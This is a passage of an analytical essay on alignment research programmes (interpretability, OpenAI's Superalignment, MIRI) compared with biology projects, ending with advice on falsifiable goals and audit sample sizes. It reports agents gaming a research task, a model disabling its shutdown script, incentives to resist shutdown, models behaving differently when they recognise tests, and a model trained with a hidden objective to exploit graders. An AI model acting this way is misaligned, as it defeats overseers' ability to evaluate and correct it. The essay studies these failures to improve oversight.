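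The goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 is therefore due in four weeks or thirteen months, depending on whether "by" means the start or the end of the year. Anthropic has not shown that it is close. Its tools have helped explain particular problems, but those cases do not show what share of all problems the tools would catch. Researchers can estimate this by planting problems in models for others to find, although planted problems may be easier to detect than natural ones. Models have also become more aware of being tested. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its activations largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour so far were modest.

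Amodei never defined "reliably" or "most", so it would be hard to dispute Anthropic's word if it declared the goal met or missed. By the ordinary meaning of those words, Anthropic will probably miss the goal. It is too early to judge his longer-term bet on a working "MRI for AI" by 2030 to 2035.

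## OpenAI's Superalignment team and MIRI: two attempts at a complete solution

Interpretability would be only part of a solution to alignment, even if Amodei's "MRI for AI" arrived on time. Two organisations set out to solve the whole problem. In July 2023 OpenAI gave its new Superalignment team four years to work out how to align AI systems much more intelligent than people, but it dissolved the team ten months later. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, had worked on the problem since the 2000s. In 2020 it announced that a main line of its research had failed, and since 2024 it has mostly tried to persuade governments to halt the development of more powerful AI.

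### Four years and a fifth of the compute

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the Superalignment team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, could arrive within the decade. The main alignment method of the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. They argued that this method would stop working once models did things people could not judge. Their goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", or by July 2027.

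The Superalignment team planned to automate most alignment research by building an AI system roughly as good at it as a person. The team would run this system on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align more capable systems step by step. To make the first automated researcher trustworthy, the team would use other AI systems to help people evaluate its work, and would run automated searches for bad behaviour and suspicious internal computations. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to check that its tests caught them.

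Sutskever and Leike called the research goal incredibly ambitious and admitted that they might fail. They also said that a solution would have to convince the wider machine learning and safety communities. But they had little basis for the date. They cited promising preliminary experiments, better measures of progress and the chance to study the problem on existing models, but none of these was evidence of how long a solution would take.

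OpenAI promised, without caveats, to dedicate 20% of the compute (computing power) it had secured by then, spread over the four years. Leike called this "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). OpenAI could decide how to use its own computers, whereas no company can guarantee a scientific discovery.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

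The team published its best-known experiment in December 2023, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). Nobody can yet test how people would supervise a superintelligence, so the team had a small model supervise a large one instead.

They first trained the small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, which it did with many mistakes. They then trained the large model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. The score is the share of the performance gap that the large model recovers:

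(large model with weak labels − small model) ÷ (large model with correct answers − small model)

If the small model gets 60% of answers right, and the large model gets 75% with weak labels and 90% with correct ones, the score is 15 ÷ 30, or 0.5. A large model that copied its teacher, mistakes included, would score 0. Burns and colleagues hoped for a higher score because a large model already knows a lot about most tasks, so the labels may only need to show it which task to do.

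GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on 22 language tasks when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2, which is several years older. It recovered nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. On chess puzzles, large models recovered almost none of the gap when they learned from the smallest models, but did better when the team trained a chain of increasingly large models, each on the labels of the one before.

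Results were weakest when models predicted which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. This task was the closest to real alignment work, and OpenAI used such predictions to train ChatGPT. Large models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on it. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human ratings alone would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

They also explained why the experiment might be too easy. A superhuman model will have been trained on a great deal of human writing, so it may imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. And GPT-4's training data included examples of people doing these tasks well, whereas a superhuman model would have no examples of superhuman work to draw on. The experiment was a good proxy task because it had a clear score and a known ceiling, but even a perfect score would not have shown that people could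 supervise a superintelligence.

### The team's dissolution

Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024, and within days OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Explaining his resignation on X, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever made no such complaint in public, but he had supported the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, six months earlier. The dispute over resources was therefore probably not the only reason the team ended.

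A few days later Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. One of them said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the figure, which could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little until the final year. In August 2024 Altman described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts "across the entire company". In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI had said it expected other teams to contribute, but it had reserved the compute for aligning superintelligence. Safety is much broader than that, and includes work that OpenAI would have to do anyway to sell its products.

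The team had less than a quarter of its promised time and, by these accounts, far less than its promised compute, so the episode provides little evidence about whether the plan could have worked.

### From alignment researcher to research intern

OpenAI later returned to the idea of an automated researcher, with a broader purpose. The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, predicted in autumn 2025 that AI would be able to do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

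Agents still relied on human direction. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents spent very little of their effort on high-level planning. Their abilities were also uneven in OpenAI's November figures. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, double the share in March. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing code for running models. It is harder to say how much this speeds up research as a whole. The evaluation group METR (2026) points out that agents may solve textbook problems well without being able to improve the highly optimised methods that leading companies use.

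In 2023 OpenAI set a deadline for solving alignment and planned to use an automated researcher to do it. Its target for March 2028 is a capability, an automated AI researcher that works on both deep learning and alignment, and it has set no date for solving alignment itself. OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself, and that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace. That same weekend Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose safety rules, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

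### What agents can do in alignment research

Leike moved to Anthropic, where he and four colleagues gave the problem his old team had posed to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working in parallel (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The agents had to train a model with 4 billion parameters on chat data labelled by a model an eighth of that size. They proposed training methods, tested them and shared their findings on a forum. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

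The agents had some advantages over the people. They worked for a total of 800 hours and could submit unlimited attempts to the program that scored them. Because that many attempts may inflate the best score, testing the methods on new tasks was fairer. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, where another leading method made performance worse.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-size commercial model. The method improved the result by half a percentage point, which could have been chance. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes it as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it had recovered 78% of the gap. So it is unclear whether anyone has tried the best method at that scale.

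Some agents cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Another was supposed to predict whether a piece of code worked, but ran the code instead. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but they could recognise the cheating because they understood the task.

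*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) moved closer to practical safety work. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce known faults such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. The agents' methods were the best results of a long search, while the human ideas were first attempts, since each person had at most eight hours to develop one idea. But the agents did no better when they started from the human ideas, which suggests that they need little expert guidance on problems like these.

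### Research that is hard to check

In all these experiments the agents had a score to improve, and Anthropic chose its problem partly for that reason. Much alignment research has no such score, and in a 2025 essay the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that this is one of the main obstacles to automating it. He expects most experimental alignment research to be about as easy to evaluate as research in biology or physics, where further experiments eventually expose bad ideas. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate, because often people can only think and argue about whether a safety plan has overlooked some danger, and philosophers and political theorists have a poor record of settling disputes that way. An agent that learned from human approval might write arguments that were persuasive but wrong.

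Carlsmith still thinks researchers have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. He suspects they can build a trustworthy automated researcher mainly through experiments, and then use it to test better ways of checking conceptual work. He also takes more ordinary failures very seriously, such as having too little time, compute or staff. The Superalignment team is an obvious example of these.

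Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute are more worried. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that the plan could lead people to release a dangerous system even if the agents are not plotting against anyone. Someone eventually has to judge from many imperfect studies whether the next model is safe. Suppose that ten studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten share the same flaw, it is still 10%. Copies of one AI model have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, so their studies are likely to share more flaws than studies by different people would.

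Human review might not catch the shared flaw, because training agents on reviewers' approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Other sciences can recover from such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and physicists abandoned the idea after later experiments and Einstein's theory. But if researchers wrongly judged a superintelligence to be safe, they might not have time to correct the mistake.

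Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. Researchers could find better ways for people to supervise work they can't fully judge, or learn to predict how agents will behave on tasks that nobody can check. The Superalignment team put both problems at the top of its plan in 2023, and neither has been solved. The team also assumed that an automated researcher would lead to an aligned superintelligence, which remains much less certain than developing the automated researcher.

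### MIRI and the shutdown button

MIRI took almost the opposite approach. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues thought that nobody could safely build a superintelligence without first understanding, in theory, what it means for an agent to reason and choose well. Their research agenda, which they called agent foundations, consisted of mathematical questions that had no good answer even for an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. In 2015 MIRI's new director, Nate Soares, described the aim as identifying what researchers still couldn't solve "even if the challenge were far simpler".

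Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues studied one such question that year, how to build an agent that lets people switch it off. An agent that always takes the action with the highest expected score might expect to score 10 if it carries on with its task and 2 if someone presses its shutdown button. It would then have a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If its designers raised the score for shutting down to 15, it would have a reason to press the button itself or scare people into pressing it.

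The designers can try adding a bonus that always makes up the difference, so that the agent expects 10 points either way. The agent then gains nothing by interfering with the button or by keeping it working. If a wire comes loose and repairing it would lose the agent 0.1 points, the agent will leave it loose. It also has no reason to make sure that other machines it builds will obey the button. Soares and his colleagues examined several proposals and found none that met all their requirements.

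The argument applies to any agent that maximises a score, however it works inside. It is useful if future AI systems are agents of this kind, but it is unclear how well it describes today's language models. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have disabled its shutdown script because its instructions were unclear. Under MIRI's theory, the cause would have been different and the fix much harder.

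MIRI's researchers did make progress on some of their questions. In 2016 they published a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The method answered a theoretical question but is far too slow for practical use.

### A failure declared

In 2017 MIRI began a second line of research, which involved more programming and sought a new basis for AI that would be easier to understand and align than neural networks. MIRI kept most of this work secret because it feared the results might help others build dangerous systems. In December 2020 it reported that progress had been slow, and that the leaders who had been most hopeful about the work now thought it had largely failed. MIRI's separate research on agent foundations continued on a small scale.

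MIRI's leaders looked for a more promising technical approach and did not find one. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication before research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, so it would argue for an international halt to developing the most advanced AI. Its agent foundations researchers left later that year to continue their work elsewhere.

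### Rival explanations

MIRI's leaders mainly blame the difficulty of the problem. If they are right, Superalignment would probably have failed even with all of its promised compute.

Another explanation is that MIRI chose the wrong approach. Paul Christiano, who had written agent foundations papers himself, argued that the first very capable AI might come from scaling up existing methods, and that researchers should learn to align such systems. In *What just happened?* (2026), a history of the field, Richard Ngo concludes that Christiano was right about how AI would develop. Companies have come much closer to human-level AI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence.

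This makes MIRI's search for an alternative to neural networks look like a poor choice, since any alternative would also have had to catch up with them. It counts less against agent foundations. Ngo is now enthusiastic about using that theory to align neural networks. He thinks both MIRI and Christiano neglected this possibility and treated an understanding of intelligence as useful mainly to people who wanted to build an aligned AI from scratch.

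A third explanation is that most of the field moved to easier problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth compares his colleagues to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on a hard theoretical problem, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob picks an easier problem and soon gets results, so he stays and funders keep paying him. After enough such choices, most of the people left in the field are working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

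MIRI's history is much like Alice's. Wentworth expects people who avoid hard problems to say, as one excuse, that their work will help with near-term AI, which can then solve the rest, and Superalignment resembles that excuse.

The mechanism is plausible, and something similar kept candidate-gene studies going long after there was good evidence against them. But Wentworth says openly that he assumes most of the field is looking in the wrong place, and he doesn't try to prove it. He also concedes that the same selection would happen if the easy problems were the right ones. So we can use his model to explain why a kind of research is popular, but not to judge whether it is useful.

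Ngo makes a more serious accusation, that "alignment" became a label for building better products. Around 2018 Christiano, Leike and others proposed ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. According to Ngo, their engineering work was on training with human feedback, which led to ChatGPT and a huge increase in AI investment, while the more ambitious methods mostly never arrived. He makes the same objection to automated alignment research, because a model that gets better at it will also get better at making AI more capable.

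Ngo's account is valuable because he worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI during this period and names the people and projects involved. But he relies partly on memory and on guesses about other people's motives. Human feedback also made models much better at doing what users ask, which is part of what alignment means. His evidence that alignment research sped up AI development is stronger than his case that the researchers were deceiving themselves.

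Wentworth and Ngo give a better explanation of why so few people took up MIRI's problems than of why MIRI failed, since MIRI employed people who worked on those problems full-time for years. Either the problems were too hard for a small group or the approach was wrong. The evidence doesn't show which, because nobody has solved alignment with a different approach either.

### Two ways of giving up

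OpenAI's original deadline is still seven months away. The company abandoned it in practice when it dissolved the team, but it doesn't seem to have said publicly that it had dropped the goal, or how much of the promised compute it had provided. Outsiders have had to rely on Leike's posts, anonymous sources and the team's published papers. They can't tell whether OpenAI lost confidence in the plan or just wanted the compute for other work.

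MIRI announced its own failure, without a revolt like the one in the Human Brain Project, and its donors and potential recruits could take the failure into account. Other researchers learned much less from the announcement, because MIRI had kept the work secret and, for the most part, did not say what the failed ideas were. DeepMind's interpretability team, by contrast, published the test that its sparse autoencoders had failed.

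## What the cases share and where AI safety differs

MIRI and OpenAI left few records for other researchers to learn from, but the biological projects left much fuller ones. The table compares the seven cases, with the Superalignment team and MIRI on separate rows. The four possible errors are a wrong date, a wrong measure of progress, weak evidence, and a mistaken belief that one achievement would lead to the next ("next step").

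| Case | Promise | Error | Who forced the change | Years from promise to change | What changed | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genomic medicine | Genetic tests and matched drugs for common diseases by 2010 | Next step, and therefore the date | Geneticists and outside critics | 12 (1999–2011) | Later dates; more research on what the genome does | The sequence; cheap sequencing |
| Candidate genes | Single genes that help explain depression | Evidence | Statistical and behavioural geneticists | 8 (2003–2011) to one journal's new rules; 16 to Border's test | Sample sizes, thresholds, replication | A few well-replicated links, mostly for other diseases |
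| Connectomics | A wiring diagram that explains the mind | Next step | Rival neuroscientists and some mapmakers | 10 (2010–2020) | Maps as shared resources, sometimes paired with recordings | Maps and tracing software |
| Human Brain Project | A simulated human brain within ten years | Next step and date | Outside neuroscientists | 6 (2009–2015) | Management; tools ahead of simulation | Brain atlas, EBRAINS |
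| BRAIN Initiative | Research tools, then an explanation of mental function | Perhaps next step | Nobody; NIH held a midway review | 5 (2014–2019) | Goals within each area; larger projects | Cell atlases and other tools |
| Mechanistic interpretability | A full account of how networks work | Measure | DeepMind's own team | 5 (2020–2025) | Proxy tasks, baselines, time limits | Probes; autoencoders as a source of ideas |
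| Superalignment | Superintelligence alignment solved in four years | Unclear, though the date had little basis | OpenAI's leaders | Under 1 (2023–2024) | OpenAI dissolved the team | Weak-to-strong experiments |
| MIRI | A new basis for AI that is easier to align | Disputed | MIRI's leaders | 3 (2017–2020) to the admission; 7 to the new strategy | Policy work ahead of research | Some theory, such as work on the shutdown problem |

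The intervals are approximate because they depend on which talk or paper counts as the promise. The next-step error is the most common. Early successes can hide it, which is partly why genomics took twelve years to change course.

Changes that began inside a programme also came sooner than those that outsiders forced. This may be weak evidence about insiders in general, because two of the three inside cases are in AI, where experiments are quick, and the table leaves out any programme whose insiders saw a problem and kept quiet.

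### Why fields recovered

Better tools helped fields deliver what they had promised. Geneticists needed cheap genome scans to find the gene variants weakly linked to schizophrenia, and gene therapy needed safer viruses. But new tools did not make researchers give up bad claims. Genome-wide scans worked from 2007, yet candidate-gene studies of depression continued for more than a decade afterward. In interpretability, the new tool caused the problem, and the older linear probe exposed it. The Human Brain Project changed course without a new tool.

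Pressure from outsiders best explains what happened at the Human Brain Project. It also fits psychiatric genetics and the claim of an "uploaded" fly, which a rival group answered in about two weeks. It fits DeepMind, MIRI and the BRAIN Initiative less well, although critics had asked interpretability researchers for baselines before DeepMind's team ran its own comparison. Having a standard that the work could fail seems to have mattered more than who applied it. Geneticists had a significance threshold and DeepMind had a baseline. The Human Brain Project had neither, and its management improved more than its science did. The US genome institute also faced plenty of criticism, and it responded with a plan that didn't specify what result would count as failure.

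The third explanation is that the fields' data, software and trained people outlived the promise, as the genome sequence, the fly maps and the brain atlas did. This helps explain why those fields kept going, but not why they corrected themselves. Such assets can even delay a correction if people mistake a growing number of users for progress. Candidate genes are the clearest counterexample, because most of the published links were false and geneticists recovered by starting again with new data.

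Eight rows are too few to settle the question, but they suggest to me that tools matter mostly for delivering the original promise, and that a field stops making bad claims only when someone applies a test it can fail. Useful assets give a field time to do both.

### British AI after the Lighthill report

All of these fields survived, so they can't show whether other fields did the same things and collapsed. British AI research is a useful comparison because it lost much of its funding in the 1970s.

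The University of Edinburgh was then one of the world's few centres of AI research. Donald Michie, who wanted to build intelligent robots, started a group there in 1963. He later recruited Christopher Longuet-Higgins and Richard Gregory, who wanted to use computers to study the mind. *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (Howe, 2007), by a later head of the department, describes how the three disagreed about the purpose of AI and fell out, and how their main funder, the Science Research Council, heard about it. According to *brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025), the council also worried that the field was not delivering what it had promised.

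The council asked the mathematician James Lighthill, who had never worked in AI, to review the field. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) found from Lighthill's papers that he spent 39 working days on the review. Agar also found that the council had steered this apparently independent reviewer beforehand.

In the text reproduced in Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report*, Lighthill supported research on automation and on computer models of the brain, but he was much harsher about the work meant to connect them, which was mainly on robots. He blamed many of the disappointments on the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid increase in the number of possibilities a program must consider as its store of knowledge grows. He judged automation against a baseline, as DeepMind did with its linear probe. His baseline was conventional engineering, which could already land an airliner more safely than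 a human pilot.

He also complained of "the lamentable failure of such inflated predictions". Some scientists were still making them in 1972, when they wrote to him that an all-purpose intelligence might be possible in the 1980s and machines more intelligent than people by 2000.

Lighthill was mostly fair about past work, but his forecasts were poor. He thought machine recognition of handwriting was completely out of reach and saw little commercial future for general machine translation, but ordinary phones now read handwriting and translate between languages.

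The council published the report in 1973, and money for basic AI research soon dried up. By 1979 Edinburgh's AI department had only four academic staff (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024, *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*). The department grew to 15 after 1983, when the British government responded to Japan's Fifth Generation computing project with its own programme.

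Edinburgh's software and researchers helped the field to return, but they did not prevent its funding from collapsing. Before the collapse, Edinburgh had produced POP-2, a programming language that British AI researchers used for years. During the lean period, its researchers developed a version of another language, Prolog, which Howe says strongly influenced the Japanese project. Edinburgh's work therefore helped create the foreign competition that brought its money back. Longuet-Higgins also supervised the doctoral thesis of Geoffrey Hinton, who went on to help develop the neural networks behind today's AI.

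How the review was done probably mattered more. The Human Brain Project's mediators were 27 scientists who listed problems to fix, and the European Commission kept funding the project. Lighthill worked alone and doubted that AI was a coherent field, which gave its researchers little to fix. Those researchers also depended heavily on one funder and did not defend themselves together. When the council invited replies, Michie objected strongly, but Longuet-Higgins disputed only one point.

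In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill wrote that the changes after his report "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", with Michie sidelined. The reorganisation may have ended the feud, and the department did produce good research, but it had only four people, so it is hard to describe it as flourishing. British AI still recovered eventually, so this case is only a partial substitute for studying fields that disappeared.

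### How far the analogy with biology goes

Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists advantages that interpretability has over neuroscience besides complete access to the network. Interpretability researchers can record neurons without noise and return to the same neurons later. They can also all study exactly the same network, whereas the mouse that a neuroscientist studies eventually dies.

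Complete access does not guarantee understanding, though. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried neuroscientists' methods on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. They used a simulation accurate enough to run three classic video games, and disabled each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped every game from starting. The other 385 each stopped only one or two games. It would be a mistake to conclude that a transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong was specific to that game, because transistors carry out simple operations such as parts of an addition. Other standard methods also found patterns, but none came close to explaining how the chip works, which engineering students learn from a textbook.

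A neuroscientist's essay, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, replies that a chip is a misleading model of a brain. Engineers design each level of a computer separately, so a single transistor's activity has little to do with the game on the screen. Brains and neural networks learn through many small adjustments that improve the behaviour of the whole, so the activity of their parts should correspond more closely to things in the outside world. This could explain why researchers find many more recognisable units in language models than in chips. The argument is plausible, but recognisable patterns are weak evidence for it because random networks can produce them too.

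Experiments that are quick and easy to run can mislead as well. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how briefly silencing one brain region in zebra finches immediately impairs their singing, yet birds that lose the region permanently recover their song. The sudden silencing had also disrupted other parts of the circuit. The opposite error can occur in language models, because when researchers remove one component, later ones partly compensate for it. Silencing or removing a part can therefore make it look more or less important than it is.

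Geneticists knew what a finished sequence would look like, an advantage that interpretability researchers lack. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that interpretability has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), current explanations typically cover only a few abilities, prompts or neurons.

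Accurate prediction is not a safe substitute for a definition. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) describes AI models that learned to predict simulated orbits very accurately but failed on related physics tasks, which suggests they had not learned Newton's laws. An explanation of a language model could likewise predict the model's behaviour in familiar cases and fail in the unfamiliar ones that matter most for safety.

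The biggest weakness of the analogy is that AI models keep changing. Neuroscientists still build on the worm map from 1986, but Anthropic has released several generations of models since it found 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Tan (2024) adds in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* that companies now surround their networks with tools, extra software and other agents, which researchers miss when they study a single network. Tan compares mechanistic interpretability to trying to cure diseases by understanding every gene, and prefers the equivalent of testing treatments to see which ones help.

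Some knowledge carries over from one model to another. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which networks of different sizes, or at different stages of training, used fairly similar procedures even though different components carried them out. A good method, or an account of a common procedure, could therefore remain useful much longer than a catalogue of one model's features, which may quickly become outdated.

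### Which lessons carry over

Biologists had time to spend a decade or more on a correction. Some forecasters expect AI to outdo top researchers within a few years, and if they are right, alignment researchers can't rely on slow improvements in tools or wait ten years to find out whether a shared database is useful. Losing a decade, as British AI did, would be even worse. But alignment researchers can still compare new methods with simple baselines, which often takes only days or weeks. These tests are worth running even if the forecasters turn out to be wrong, as Lighthill's correspondents did.

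A capable model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas genes don't change because someone is sequencing them. This makes larger samples, one of the most successful remedies in genetics, less useful for AI safety. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, running ten thousand recognisable tests instead of a hundred will make the result more precise but still wrong, much as pooling the biased depression studies did. As in the other fields, researchers need a second kind of evidence with different weaknesses. Anthropic sought such evidence for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing the model's apparent awareness of being tested.

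The companies that build AI systems also fund much of the research on their safety. Biology had conflicts of interest too, including among the Human Brain Project's leaders and for the lead researcher in the trial that killed Jesse Gelsinger. But public bodies had authority over both projects, and investigators could establish much of what had gone wrong. AI companies control the models and computers that outsiders would need to check their claims, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much computing power the Superalignment team received. Independent scrutiny is therefore at least as important as it was in biology, and harder to arrange. DeepMind's team published its negative results, but researchers can't rely on every company to allow that.

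Finally, some failures in AI safety may be impossible to reverse. After Gelsinger's death, researchers went back to basic problems and gene therapy eventually worked. Alignment researchers can recover similarly from a failed research programme. MIRI and the Superalignment team lost time and money, but other people can still try their ideas. But if a company releases a very powerful system after wrongly concluding that it is safe, researchers may not get a second attempt.

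Patience and reusable tools are therefore good reasons to keep funding a research programme after a disappointment, but not to release a system. A better model for that decision is the certification of the automatic landing system that Lighthill admired. Before certifying it, the British air safety authority demanded convincing evidence that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. Alignment researchers can't yet provide comparable evidence for a highly capable AI system.

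## Setting goals and measuring progress

The British air safety authority could judge the landing system because it had decided in advance how rarely a system must fail to count as safe. Few of the promises in these cases came with such a standard. Before they have results to defend, alignment researchers can set one by deciding what kind of goal they have and what result would count against them.

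### Four kinds of goal

The biological projects had four different goals: tools, maps, explanations and practical benefits. A tool lets researchers do something new, such as sequence DNA cheaply. A map records what is there, and an explanation accounts for how it works. A practical benefit is something people outside the field would notice, such as fewer heart attacks. Researchers make the next-step error when they treat success at one of these goals as evidence of success at the next. For mechanistic interpretability, the table gives examples of evidence that could show success at each goal separately.

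| Goal | Example | Evidence needed | What would still be unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Software that breaks a model's activations into features | It recovers most of the features that researchers planted in artificial data, including rare ones | Whether it does so in a real model |
| Map | A catalogue of one model's features and connections | A measured error rate, and other teams finding the same features | What the features do |
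| Explanation | An account of how the model comes to deceive a user | Correct predictions of what happens in new situations when researchers change the model's internals | Whether the knowledge makes anyone safer |
| Practical benefit | Auditors catch more deceptive models | A clear lead over auditors using the simplest method, on models new to both groups | Whether real deception resembles the test cases |

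Researchers don't always have to complete these steps in order. Doctors can choose a drug from a tumour's mutations without fully understanding the cancer, and DeepMind's linear probe detected harmful requests without showing how the model processed them. A field that skips the explanation in this way can claim the practical benefit, but it can't claim to understand the mechanism. A tool or a map can also be worth funding on its own, as long as its makers promise nothing more. Progress on it is easier to check, as with the BRAIN Initiative's cell census.

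People also easily mistake a measure of one thing for a measure of another. METR's "time horizon" is how long humans take to do the tasks that an AI system can complete about half the time. In a January note published by METR (2026), one of the measure's main developers warned that many people overstate its precision, and that it does not show how long an AI system can work independently, even though that is what its name seems to mean.

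Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, call this a problem of validity, meaning how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. Their statement of research priorities came out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. They note that tests of AI systems' values can give very different results after simple changes to the experiment's design.

### Turning a slogan into a test

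"Interpretability will detect deception" is a typical vague promise, because it has no date and a single success would fulfil it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Interpretability researchers have the same problem, and Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for them to make falsifiable and reproducible claims.

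A research team could promise this instead:

> By 31 December 2027, we will test our method on 320 models from an independent group. Half will have a hidden habit of deceiving users, and half only harmless quirks. Auditors using our method will identify the deception in at least 17 more of the 160 deceptive models than equally skilled auditors who can only chat with the models, and will wrongly flag at most 8 of the 160 harmless models as deceptive. If they miss either target, we will publish the result and stop developing the method for detecting deception.

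This version has a date, a baseline, a threshold and a result that would end the project. If the method failed, the team could still use it for something else, such as finding flaws in training data, but they would have to make a new claim and test that separately.

The limit on false positives matters because seriously deceptive models may be rare. Suppose one model in 100 is deceptive, and the method flags 70% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. Among 1,000 models, it would flag 7 of the 10 deceptive ones and about 50 honest ones, so about seven in eight flagged models would be honest. A company could still use the method to decide which models to examine more closely, but a flag alone would not be enough to act on.

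### How many cases are enough

Smaller tests are tempting because models with planted flaws take work to make. Suppose a new method finds 14 of 20 planted flaws (70%) and the baseline finds 11 (55%). This is weak evidence of progress, because if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap of three or more flaws in either direction about 40% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the new method's lead runs from about −15 to +45 percentage points, so it could be far better than the baseline or noticeably worse.

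A test this small would also usually miss a real improvement. If the true success rates are 70% and 55%, 20 cases per method give only about a one-in-six chance of a statistically significant result. To raise that chance to 80%, the number of cases per method has to be:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 160

As in the calculation for gene studies, 1.96 is the conventional significance threshold and 0.84 is the extra margin for 80% power. The second bracket reflects how much the results vary by chance, and 0.15 is the difference researchers want to detect. Because the formula squares this difference, detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many cases.

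With 160 cases per method, the smallest statistically significant lead is about 17 flaws, which is why the rewritten promise uses that figure. A method with no real advantage would reach that lead about 3% of the time. A method with a true lead of 15 percentage points would reach it about 80% of the time, so the team is accepting a one-in-five risk of abandoning a method that good. If that risk seems too high, the team needs more cases, because lowering the threshold instead would let more useless methods through.

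Testing both methods on the same flaws can reduce the number of flaws needed, because only those that one method finds and the other misses help show which method is better. If the new method found everything the baseline found and more, a little over 50 flaws would be enough. If the two methods overlapped only by chance, researchers would still need about 160. Twenty flaws would be too few even with the most favourable overlap. The new method would then find the baseline's 11 flaws plus three others, and three disagreements have a one-in-four chance of all favouring the same method by luck.

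### Blind searches for hidden flaws

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an early blind audit of this kind. They trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting the biases of the automated graders that score models during training, even when users would not want the result. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that found it could examine the model's internals and training data, while the team that failed could only send the model questions.

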